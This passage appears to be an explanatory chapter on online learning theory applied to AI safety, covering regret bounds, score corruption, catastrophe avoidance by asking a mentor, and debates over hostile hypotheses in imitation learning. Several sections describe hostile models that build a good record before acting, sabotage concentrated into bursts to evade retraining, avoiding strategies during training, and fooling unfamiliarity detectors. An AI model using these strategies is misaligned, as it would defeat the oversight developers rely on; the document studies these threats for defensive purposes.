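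Regret is higher if each change of model adds to the firm's losses, for example by taking up staff time. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, prove that regret then grows with T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, whereas it grows with √T if the firm scores every model. A construction by Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, shows why. Suppose two models' losses drift up and down together for 1,000 days, but one model's loss is always 0.1 lower. A firm that scores both models sees the difference on the first day, but a firm that scores only the model it uses can't separate the difference from the drift unless it switches, and it needs about 100 switches to be confident. If each switch adds one unit of loss, finding the better model adds about 100 units, which is about as much as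 the firm would lose by using the worse model for all 1,000 days.

Partial scoring also lets an attacker succeed by falsifying far fewer scores. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker that sees which option the firm chose before falsifying its score. A rule with low regret seldom tries an option that looks inferior, so once the best model has a bad record, the attacker has to falsify its scores only on the few days when the firm tries it again.

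Their theorem covers any rule for choosing between two options that doesn't account for attacks and normally has regret of order √T. Total corruption of order T^(1/2 + 2ε) can force regret of order T^(1 − ε), for any ε below 1/8. With ε = 0.05 and a million days, again ignoring constants, about 4,000 units of corruption cause about 500,000 units of regret. If the firm knows the attacker's budget, it can add a bonus to a model's score when the probability of choosing that model reaches a new low. This reduces regret to order √T + (budget × log T), or about 56,000 in the same example.

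### Good records that make the next day worse

Correct scores for every model can also mislead the firm if its choices affect later events. Suppose one model drafts careful declarations and another cuts corners. The customs office inspects every shipment on the day after it notices a shortcut, and the firm's losses are as follows:

| | Day without inspections | Day with inspections |
|---|---|---|
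| Careful model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corner-cutting model | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The corner-cutting model scores better by 0.1 every day, so any rule based on daily records shifts weight towards it. A firm that always follows it loses 699 units in 1,000 days and has zero regret, since the careful model would have done worse on each of those days. If the firm had followed the careful model from the start, it would have faced no inspections and lost 200 units. A hostile advisor can therefore build the best record on the panel by making every later day worse, without deceiving the grader.

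This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The customs office plays *tit-for-tat*, copying the other player's previous move. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) uses the game to show that conventional weighting rules learn to defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which two players with low ordinary regret end up with a payoff of 0.2 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each.

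Policy regret, introduced earlier, detects the problem. Write ℓₜ(i₁, …, iₜ) for the loss on day t if the firm has followed advisors i₁ to iₜ. Then

policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(i₁, …, iₜ) − min over i of Σ ℓₜ(i, …, i)

Ordinary regret replaces the last term with ℓₜ(i₁, …, iₜ₋₁, i), which changes only the current day's choice. For the firm that cut corners, policy regret is 499.

No rule can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with the adversary from their earlier example, which punishes one first choice forever. Randomising helps only a little, because at least one of the firm's ten models must have a 10% or greater chance of being chosen first. If the adversary punishes that choice, the firm's expected policy regret is about 100 or more over 1,000 days and grows in proportion to time.

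A firm may also have to choose which kind of regret to keep low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment that gives a reward of ½ for repeating the same action a third time, 1 for changing after two identical actions, and 0 whenever the previous two actions differ. The best plan is never to change, which earns ½ a day. But its ordinary regret is also ½ a day, because a change on any single day would have earned 1. The only way to keep ordinary regret low is to earn almost nothing. The conflict disappears when both sides use low-regret rules that respond only slightly to the last few rounds. Many standard rules do this, but a hostile party has no reason to use one.

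### Opponents that forget

Arora and colleagues' positive result applies when losses depend only on the current choice and the m choices before it. The firm divides time into blocks, follows one advisor throughout each block, and treats the block's average loss as a single score. Only the losses in the first m days of a block still depend on the previous advisor's choices.

With 16-day blocks, the careful model has at most one day of inspections per block, so its average loss is at most 0.24. The corner-cutting model averages at least 0.66, so the better long-term choice now has the better record. The firm should use only the scores of the model it followed, because a score for the other model describes a day that the other model would not have faced. If R(J) is the ordinary regret of the underlying rule over J rounds and b is the block length, then

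policy regret ≤ b × R(T/b) + mT/b + b

For two models over 10,000 days, with 16-day blocks and a standard bandit rule, this bound is about 1,890. Always following the corner-cutting model gives a policy regret of about 5,000.

The table shows how the lowest achievable policy regret grows with T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir proved the third row's lower bound for full scoring in a setting where the range of losses can drift slowly.

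| What the loss depends on | Every advisor scored | Only the followed advisor scored |
|---|---|---|
| Today's choice only | √T | √T |
| Today's choice, plus a cost for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Today's choice and a few earlier ones (at least two) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| The whole history | T | T |

Over 10,000 days, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464. Scoring every advisor helps a lot when the only complication is a switching cost, but it doesn't improve the rate when the environment reacts to recent choices in more general ways.

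An opponent that looks back only one day can still punish a single action forever. Suppose the customs office inspects today if the firm cut corners or was inspected yesterday. One shortcut then leads to inspections every day afterward. Liu and colleagues point out that opponents can carry information forward through their own actions in this way, which can make low regret impossible even with a one-day memory. They prove that low regret requires some limit on how well opponents can tell past histories apart. Their algorithms assume a stronger condition, that the influence of past events fades exponentially.

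De Farias and Megiddo's rule follows each advisor for longer and longer stretches. In the long run it does as well as the best advisor would have done alone, provided that the average result of following an advisor eventually settles at a value that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes an environment that violates this condition. Neither of two advisors incurs any loss as long as the firm keeps following the one it chose first, but once the firm tries the other, both lose a full unit every day from then on. Any rule that learns by trying alternatives soon causes this permanent loss, and changing the weights afterwards can't reverse it.

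## Why low regret does not rule out a catastrophe

A firm that scores every model correctly can still suffer permanent damage on the first day from one irreversible decision. Suppose it consults 100 equally weighted models about running its computer systems and follows one chosen at random in proportion to weight, as randomised Hedge requires. That day, 99 models recommend routine maintenance and one recommends permanently deleting all the firm's records, which would put it out of business.

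The firm has a 1% chance of following that advice. The learning rate does not affect this chance, because the firm has not yet scored any model. If 1,000 firms used the same panel, about ten would fail on the first day.

The regret bound allows a catastrophe because it scales with the largest possible loss. Suppose going out of business costs $100 million. If the firm halves weights and knows only that one of the 100 models is perfect, the bound on its total expected loss is 9.2 times that amount, or $920 million. Even certain bankruptcy would cost far less than that, so the bound does not rule it out. If no decision could cost more than $1,000, the same bound would limit the total expected loss to $9,200.

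Expected losses also do not show how the harm is distributed. A certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million count equally towards expected regret. But under a written specification of how an AI model should behave, quoted in *SIGMA* (2026), the model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when the consequences may be irreversible.

A deterministic weighted vote avoids the 1% risk, because a model with 1% of the weight can't outvote the other 99, but a coalition of models can. The table shows how the chance that the firm deletes its records depends on how many models recommend it. The third column assumes that these models repeat the advice every day, that the firm halves their weights each evening, and that the other models never err.

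| Models recommending deletion | Random choice, day one | Random choice, repeated advice | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 0% |
| 49 | 49% | 78% | 0% |
| 51 | 51% | 80% | 100% |

Randomising improved the regret bound, but it gives every model with any weight a chance to cause an irreversible act. The weighted vote prevents small groups from doing this, but it gives no protection once a coalition holds most of the weight. A single model can also gain most of the weight by building a good record. If it is right on seven days when the other 99 models are all wrong, its share of the weight rises from 1% to 56%.

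### Low stakes and high stakes

How much this matters depends on how much harm one decision can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Then only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In high-stakes situations, some actions can lead to catastrophe. For these, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) sets the goal of avoiding even a single catastrophic failure during deployment. This is hard because a rare failure may never come up in training and so go uncorrected.

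Christiano's formal definition uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming that the system makes good decisions afterwards. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on today's data. Over T decisions, the aim is to lose no more, compared with a well-behaved system, than an amount of order

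ρ × k × √T

If one decision can cost at most $1,000 and the developer retrains after every ten decisions, the limit is $1 million over 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants. If one decision can cost $100 million instead, the limit is $100 billion. The limit is useful only when ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Because ρ includes lasting effects, the definition also covers the model that cut corners on customs declarations. A shortcut that leads to a year of inspections counts as one decision with a large loss. The argument starts with a system that makes every decision well, then swaps in the actual decisions one at a time. Each swap loses the difference in value between the good decision and the actual one, and the total shortfall is the sum of these differences. Online learning can keep this sum small if it has accurate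 values to learn from. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute the values exactly, since some depend on facts that emerge years later.

The case for relying on online learning is strong in low-stakes settings. The developer can train the system on decisions as they arise, without having to anticipate every difficult one. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it and the mistakes in between do little harm. The developer also doesn't have to discover a hostile model's motives, because its bad decisions lead to retraining before they add up to anything irreversible. A model that behaves well to build up weight for an important decision gains little if no decision matters much more than the rest.

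The argument has two gaps. First, the √T bound holds for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, but on heuristic grounds. Second, small decisions can add up to serious harm, and retraining can't correct harm that the scores miss. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, and conditions still deteriorate because people don't understand what the AI systems are doing at each step.

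### A safety case that depends on low stakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a particular use. In this one, the developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a model that simulates human judgement picks the winner. The safety case is meant to show that this training limits the agent's errors to a small fraction of cases, and that further training during deployment keeps errors that rare.

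Buhl and colleagues then design the setting so that a few errors can't do much harm. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The developers reset the data centre afterwards and use the paper only if it passes several rounds of debate. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, so their case holds only if sabotage requires more bad actions than the agent can take in one run.

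Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of one per run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors are independent, it succeeds about once in ten million runs. A hostile agent with the same average could instead behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, so that sabotage succeeds once in ten runs. The developer therefore has to retrain the agent often enough to interrupt such a burst, and needs evidence that the retraining is frequent enough.

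If one bad action is enough for sabotage, even independent errors cause it in 63% of runs. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't work in high-stakes settings, and think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in those settings. Online training corrects errors only after they happen, so the developer would need other evidence that the agent isn't just behaving well during training. As one partial remedy, they suggest generating many candidate actions and checking them before the agent takes any.

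They also consider the argument weak with current techniques, even when the stakes are low. A major gap is that a model may avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In high-stakes settings, the quantity to control is the probability of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) builds a theory around this probability. In its model, an agent sees a new situation each day and either acts or asks a *mentor*, a trusted supervisor who shows what they would do. The day's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe that day, given that none has happened yet. The product of the daily payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period.

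The agent's regret compares its product with the mentor's:

regret = ln(product of mentor's payoffs) − ln(product of agent's payoffs)

If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04.

This standard is much stricter than ordinary low regret. In the conventional theory, a total regret of 100 over 10,000 days is good because it averages 0.01 per day. If 0.01 is the daily chance of catastrophe, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving the first 100 days and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 10,000 days, it needs an average daily risk of about one in a million. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as the period gets longer.

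The agent never observes the payoffs, since people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, so it needs a way to apply them to new situations. The paper assumes *local generalisation*, which means that copying the mentor's choice from a similar situation adds little risk:

added risk ≤ L × (distance between the two situations)

Here L is a constant. In the paper's example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot.

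### What happens when the agent asks too seldom

Local generalisation alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of days as the period gets longer, its worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero. This holds for any algorithm, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof represents each situation as a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many sections. The agent has two possible actions. In each section, one is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and a separate coin toss decides which. The mentor's answer about one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

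Take a million days, 10,000 questions and L = 1. The proof then uses 100,000 sections, so the agent never asks about at least 90,000 of them. In those sections it can only guess, which leads to about 450,000 wrong choices. Each carries an average risk of only 2.5 in a million, but together they give a 68% chance of catastrophe. The same calculation for other numbers of questions gives:

| Share of days on which the agent asks | Chance of catastrophe over a million days |
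|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

Each choice here is far less dangerous than deleting the firm's records. An agent can therefore reject every obviously reckless proposal and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe by taking small risks it never asks about.

### When a few questions are enough

The coin tosses make the problem hard because knowing the mentor's choice in some sections doesn't help predict it in others. The positive result assumes that the mentor's *policy*, the rule for what the mentor does in each situation, belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

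One measure of simplicity is the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. For a class of 100 policies, it is at most six, the same limit as for the halving rule. The theorem also covers classes with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations on which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For these classes, the situations must be partly random, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly.

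The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. It gives each policy a weight and picks one at random in proportion to weight. The policy proposes an action.
2. It looks through its recorded answers from the mentor for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is similar enough, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
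4. On some randomly chosen days it asks anyway, and cuts the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.

In the opening example, the agent has no recorded answers on day one, so it asks the mentor. If the mentor never chooses to delete the records, the agent has no precedent for deleting them on later days either. It therefore asks whenever a policy proposes deleting them, even if the policies in favour hold 99% of the weight. A hostile policy can still make the agent take a familiar action in slightly the wrong circumstances, but local generalisation limits the risk from each mistake.

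The added risk is at most the number of mistakes times the risk of each one. Hedge limits the number, and the check limits the risk. If n numbers describe a situation, then over T decisions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

T^(1/(2n+1)) × T^(−2/(2n+1)) = T^(−1/(2n+1))

With a million decisions and n = 1, that is 100 mistakes, each with a risk of one in 10,000, for a total risk of 1%. The table also leaves out those factors, so its figures are useful only for comparison.

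| Numbers describing a situation | Decisions | Bound on regret | Share of decisions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A million | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 | A trillion | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10 | A million | 0.52 | 72% |
| 10 | A trillion | 0.27 | 52% |

Both the regret and the rate of asking for help approach zero, but very slowly when situations are complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the class has a finite VC dimension and situations are partly random. They chose local generalisation over Bayesian methods, which can ask for help when plausible models disagree, because Bayesian calculations are often intractable in complex environments.

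### When actions determine later situations

The theorem compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so an agent that has ruined its position is compared with a mentor who starts from that ruined position. Ordinary regret had the same flaw in the customs inspection example. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by having the agent and the mentor each face the consequences of their own choices.

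In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result by trial and error. If regret compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would earn from the start, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1 over T days. Regret then includes the lasting effect of the first mistake. A mentor solves the problem because the agent can ask before it chooses.

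Under nearly the same assumptions as before, the algorithm's average regret per day and the rate at which it asks the mentor both approach zero. Local generalisation must now also mean that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation leads to similar consequences.

Most of the proof shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The earlier guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, so "catastrophe" can mean ending up in any set of situations the mentor would have avoided. If the bound on the added risk is R, the agent loses at most about R in expected reward each day, because daily rewards never exceed 1. Its total regret is at most (T + 1) × R, which is about ten units over 1,000 days if R is 1%.

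The final bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers describe a situation. For a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on questions is about 3% of decisions when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as barely sublinear when n is large, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent examples at the start would help considerably, since it currently has to learn everything by asking.

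### What the results require of the mentor

Both papers allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as that mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the period, the guarantee allows the agent a slightly higher chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

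The mentor must also answer whenever the agent asks, before the agent acts, which would be difficult for decisions that take milliseconds. The mentor's policy is also assumed to be fixed, so the same situation always leads to the same choice. A supervisor who gets tired would violate this assumption, and so would one whom a hostile model could gradually win over.

A hostile party that influences which situations arise could also overload the mentor with questions. The bound on the number of questions includes a term that grows with the nth power of the distance between the two most dissimilar situations, where n is how many numbers describe each situation. If n is ten, doubling that distance multiplies the term by 1,024.

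Finally, the agent has to recognise when it needs help. The algorithms don't need to know L, but they assume that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Researchers have studied such detectors widely for tasks like image classification but less for AI agents, as Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. If a hostile party makes a dangerous situation look familiar to the detector, the agent acts without asking, and neither theorem limits the harm.

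## Rules that act only when plausible models agree

A Bayesian agent can keep many hypotheses about what a trusted person would do, and ask that person when the plausible hypotheses disagree. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues instead ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. The Bayesian agent uses each hypothesis's predictions as advice on how to act, and some hypotheses may be adversarial. For example, one might predict the person's choices perfectly for years and then predict that the person would do something disastrous.

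### Taking the lowest probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to an agent that learns to act as a human *demonstrator* would. Each of the agent's hypotheses gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take next. The agent weights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, but it updates the weights only when the demonstrator has chosen an action. Each decision then has three steps:

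1. The agent ranks the hypotheses by weight. It trusts a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any trusted hypothesis assigns to it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%. With the probability left over, the agent asks the demonstrator to choose.

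Suppose the firm uses such an agent to run its computer systems at night, with its human administrator as the demonstrator. The agent has three hypotheses, and α is 1%, so it trusts all three:

| | Weight | Install updates | Wait | Delete all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis B | 37% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hypothesis C | 3% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Weighted average | | 60.8% | 36.8% | 2.4% |
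| Lowest probability | | 10% | 10% | 0% |

An agent that followed the weighted average would have a 2.4% chance of deleting the records. The agent that requires agreement has a 10% chance of installing the updates, a 10% chance of waiting, and an 80% chance of asking the administrator. Even if C held 97% of the weight, this agent would not delete the records on its own as long as it still trusted A or B.

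If the agent asks and the administrator installs the updates, C's weight drops to 0.5% and the agent stops trusting it. If the three hypotheses make the same predictions the next night, the agent has a 50% chance of installing updates, a 30% chance of waiting, and only a 20% chance of asking. The agent can trust C again if C predicts later choices better than the other hypotheses do.

As long as the agent trusts a hypothesis that rules out an action, a hostile hypothesis can therefore only make the agent ask, not take that action.

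### How long the true hypothesis stays trusted

The guarantees assume that one hypothesis describes the demonstrator exactly. If its prior weight is w, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent trusts it at every step, forever, with a probability of at least

1 − α/w

If A is the true hypothesis in the example, this is 1 − 0.01/0.6, or 98.3%.

The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight never rises on average when the demonstrator follows that hypothesis. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this inverse to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, buying the stock would be profitable on average. The true hypothesis therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior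 weight. Hostile hypotheses may by chance predict better than the true one for a while, but they are unlikely to displace it.

### How often the agent asks

For the number of questions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum runs over all future decisions, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the agent may never stop asking completely. The limit is very loose. In the example it is 156 million, so the agent could ask at every one of its first 156 million decisions. The limit is even higher when the true hypothesis has a small prior weight w, because α must be smaller than w and the limit therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better limit is possible.

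One proposal is for the demonstrator to make the first N decisions alone, so that the true hypothesis gains weight before the agent starts to act. This works well if many of the wrong hypotheses make early errors. For example, if half of the weight is on hypotheses that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation roughly doubles the true hypothesis's weight. The approach works badly if each wrong hypothesis errs only once, at a different time, because each observation then removes only one of them.

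In a simulation, the agent asked far less often than the bound permits. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, deciding each time whether the restaurant should have features such as a Michelin star or many vegetarian dishes. Each client has four such features, and the travel agent requires each one with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or about 531,000, hypotheses. A client quits when the recommendations are strong evidence that someone has got these probabilities wrong.

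Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked the human about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about 12,300 steps per run, so the human handled 4% of requests. With α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, the theorem's limit would have been about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The learner was still cautious after 1,000 steps. For one client, the hypothesis with the most weight gave a combination of features a 22% chance, other trusted hypotheses gave it between 11% and 44%, and the learner used 11%.

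The simulation shows that the rule can learn quickly from ordinary data. However, none of the hypotheses was adversarial, and the true one was deliberately included.

### Events that the human would rarely cause

Matching the demonstrator's individual choices is not enough if small differences can build up over time. The main theorem therefore covers whole sequences of events. Let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t decisions if the demonstrator made all of them, and let s be the limit on the sum in the previous section. When p is tiny, the probability that the event happens under the agent, while the true hypothesis stays trusted, is at most roughly

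t² × s / (ln(1/p))³

This limit approaches zero as p does, regardless of what the event is or how bad it would be. The theorem also requires the world to respond to an action the same way whether the agent or the human chose it.

The logarithm makes the convergence extremely slow. With the numbers from the example and 1,000 decisions, the limit falls below 100% only if p is less than about 10^−23,000. A simple calculation gives a tighter limit for short periods. While the true hypothesis stays trusted, the agent's own probability for an action is never higher than the demonstrator's, and asking can add at most the same amount again. In the example, the chance of waiting rises from 30% under the administrator to 34% under the agent, because the agent waits on its own 10% of the time and asks the administrator 80% of the time, and the administrator chooses to wait in 30% of those cases. Each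 decision can therefore at most double the probability of a sequence. Over 20 decisions, an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the human has at most about a one-in-a-million chance under the agent.

Neither limit accounts for the chance, up to 1.7% in the example, that the agent stops trusting the true hypothesis. To guard against a catastrophe, the firm would want that chance to be far smaller, which requires a far smaller α. But dividing α by 1,000 multiplies the limit on the number of questions by a billion.

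### Why the number of questions can explode

Michael Cohen presented the result in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). *Inner alignment* is the problem of making sure that a search for accurate models doesn't select one that has its own goals and predicts well only to gain influence. In the comments, Christiano objected that the number of questions must grow with 1/w in the worst case, whereas the regret of a Bayesian mixture grows only with its logarithm. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses, the argument goes as follows:

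1. One hypothesis is correct, and the other 99 are hostile. The firm has to make 100 decisions, and a mistake on any of them could be catastrophic.
2. On 99 of the decisions, 98 hostile hypotheses agree with the correct one. The remaining hostile hypothesis dissents, and it is a different one each time.
3. On one decision, which the firm can't identify in advance, all the hostile hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action, and only the correct one dissents.
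4. On every decision, the firm sees a single hypothesis disagreeing with the rest. It can't tell whether the dissenter is a liar or the only honest one, so it has to ask all 100 times.

Cohen pointed out that the decisions are not quite alike, because each answer eliminates a hypothesis, but accepted the conclusion and added that the paper's bound is even worse. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the firm may need to ask about a million questions. Christiano thought the prior weight for a realistic model of a person would probably be below 2^(−10¹⁴), in which case the number of questions would have about 30 trillion digits.

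Halving needs only a logarithmic number of mistakes because it follows the majority, but the majority would have caused the catastrophe. Researchers in learning theory have studied how the number of permitted mistakes affects the number of questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes the strictest version, *Knows What It Knows* learning, in which the learner may abstain but may never give a wrong answer. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an algorithm for N hypotheses that makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million hypotheses, this gives:

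| Mistakes permitted | Most abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

The firm can ask far fewer questions if it is allowed one mistake, though in a high-stakes setting that mistake may be catastrophic. It follows the majority whenever fewer than 1,000 hypotheses dissent, and asks otherwise. Each question then removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so it asks at most 1,000 times. If following the majority is ever a mistake, only the dissenting hypotheses remain. There are fewer than 1,000 of them, so the firm can require unanimity from then on and ask fewer than 1,000 further questions.

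### Tolerating a known amount of hostile weight

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied to Christiano's objection with a rule that needs far fewer questions if most of the prior weight is not hostile. Suppose that hostile hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most e, and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least d. Kosoy's sketch covers yes-or-no decisions and hypotheses that make definite predictions. The agent drops every hypothesis with a prior weight below d at the start, and every hypothesis that an answer contradicts later on. It then compares the remaining prior weight on each side:

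- If one side leads by more than e, or the other side has no weight left, the agent follows the leading side.
- Otherwise, it asks.

If one side leads by more than e, it would still win even if the agent removed every hostile hypothesis. If e is 1%, for example, the agent acts when the split is 60% to 40% but asks when it is 50.3% to 49.7%.

At first, the agent asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log(1/e) questions, the total is down to roughly e. From then on, each answer removes at least one hypothesis, which has a weight of at least d, so about e/d more questions are enough. The total is roughly

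log(1/e) + e/d

| Most hostile weight (e) | Least weight of the truth (d) | Questions, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 17 |
| 1% | One in a million | 10,000 |
| One in a million | One in ten million | 30 |

In Christiano's example, hostile hypotheses have 99% of the weight (e) and the truth has 1% (d), so the formula still gives about 100 questions. The number is large because the hostile hypotheses have so much weight. A low prior weight for the truth adds few questions if hostile hypotheses also have little weight. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions when the human demonstrator's choices are never random. If the choices are partly random, a hostile hypothesis can be misleading with only slight shifts in its probabilities, and Christiano expected the number of questions to rise to about (e/d)².

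Kosoy's rule allows action even when hypotheses with 40% of the weight disagree, on the assumption that following any set of non-hostile hypotheses is safe. That assumption may fail over several decisions because, according to a reply in the same discussion, a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis.

### The dispute over e/d

Christiano thought there was a significant chance that e/d is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Asking that many questions at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. The figure comes from a common way of setting prior weights, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. A good model of a person might take a trillion bits to describe. A hostile model only 100 bits shorter, a difference of one part in ten billion, would have 2¹⁰⁰ times the prior weight of the honest one.

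Cohen expected an honest model to be shorter than a hostile one. A hostile model has to predict what the person would do and also choose when to lie, so removing the second part should leave a simpler, honest model. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A short program could describe an intelligent agent that works out how people behave, and it might be shorter than any direct description of the person. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need a set of trusted hypotheses, because the simplest accurate one would be safe.

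They also disagreed about timing. One question exposes every hypothesis that lies at that moment, so the human has to answer many questions only if hostile hypotheses lie at different times. Cohen doubted that they would, because some moments offer much more to gain than others, and a hypothesis that lies at a poor moment helps only the other hostile hypotheses, by using up the human's time. Christiano replied that if the human will answer a billion questions and there are two billion competent hostile hypotheses, the agent must have at most a 50% chance of asking at some of the two billion best moments for a lie. Since the hypotheses are competent, the firm should expect to lose at least half of what it would lose from the two-billionth-best lie.

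Kosoy hoped to design prior weights that give hostile hypotheses no special advantage, and argued that most flaws in such a design would affect e and d about equally. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw. Nobody in the discussion derived a value for e/d, so the firm can't tell from these arguments whether to expect ten questions or 10³⁰.

### When asking is dangerous

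All these rules assume that asking is safe, which Kosoy said people should question. Abram Demski, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), sees this as the most serious flaw in rules that require agreement. Although a hostile hypothesis can't determine the agent's action, it can determine when the agent stops to ask. It could make a self-driving car hand over control in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or trigger a question when the human is likely to answer badly. Christiano raised a related worry that many systems built this way might all stop and wait at the same moment.

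The human must stay available for as long as the agent operates, because a wrong hypothesis may match the truth for an arbitrarily long time before its predictions differ. Demski notes that if the hypotheses are programs up to a given length, no computable formula limits how long it may take to expose the last wrong one. The firm therefore can't remove the need for a human by first training the agent somewhere safe.

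### Checking an action for harm

An imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates. An agent can do better if it pursues a reward but is penalised for actions that a trusted policy would rarely choose. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows why the choice of policy matters. If the agent always deletes the records, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the trusted policy's probability of deleting them. If that policy is the weighted average from the table, the probability is 2.4% and the penalty is only 3.7, which a large enough reward would outweigh. If the policy instead uses the lowest probability that any trusted hypothesis gives, which is zero, the penalty is infinite. The paper calls this stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do". The agent must be free to do nothing, because sometimes the trusted hypotheses will not agree on any action.

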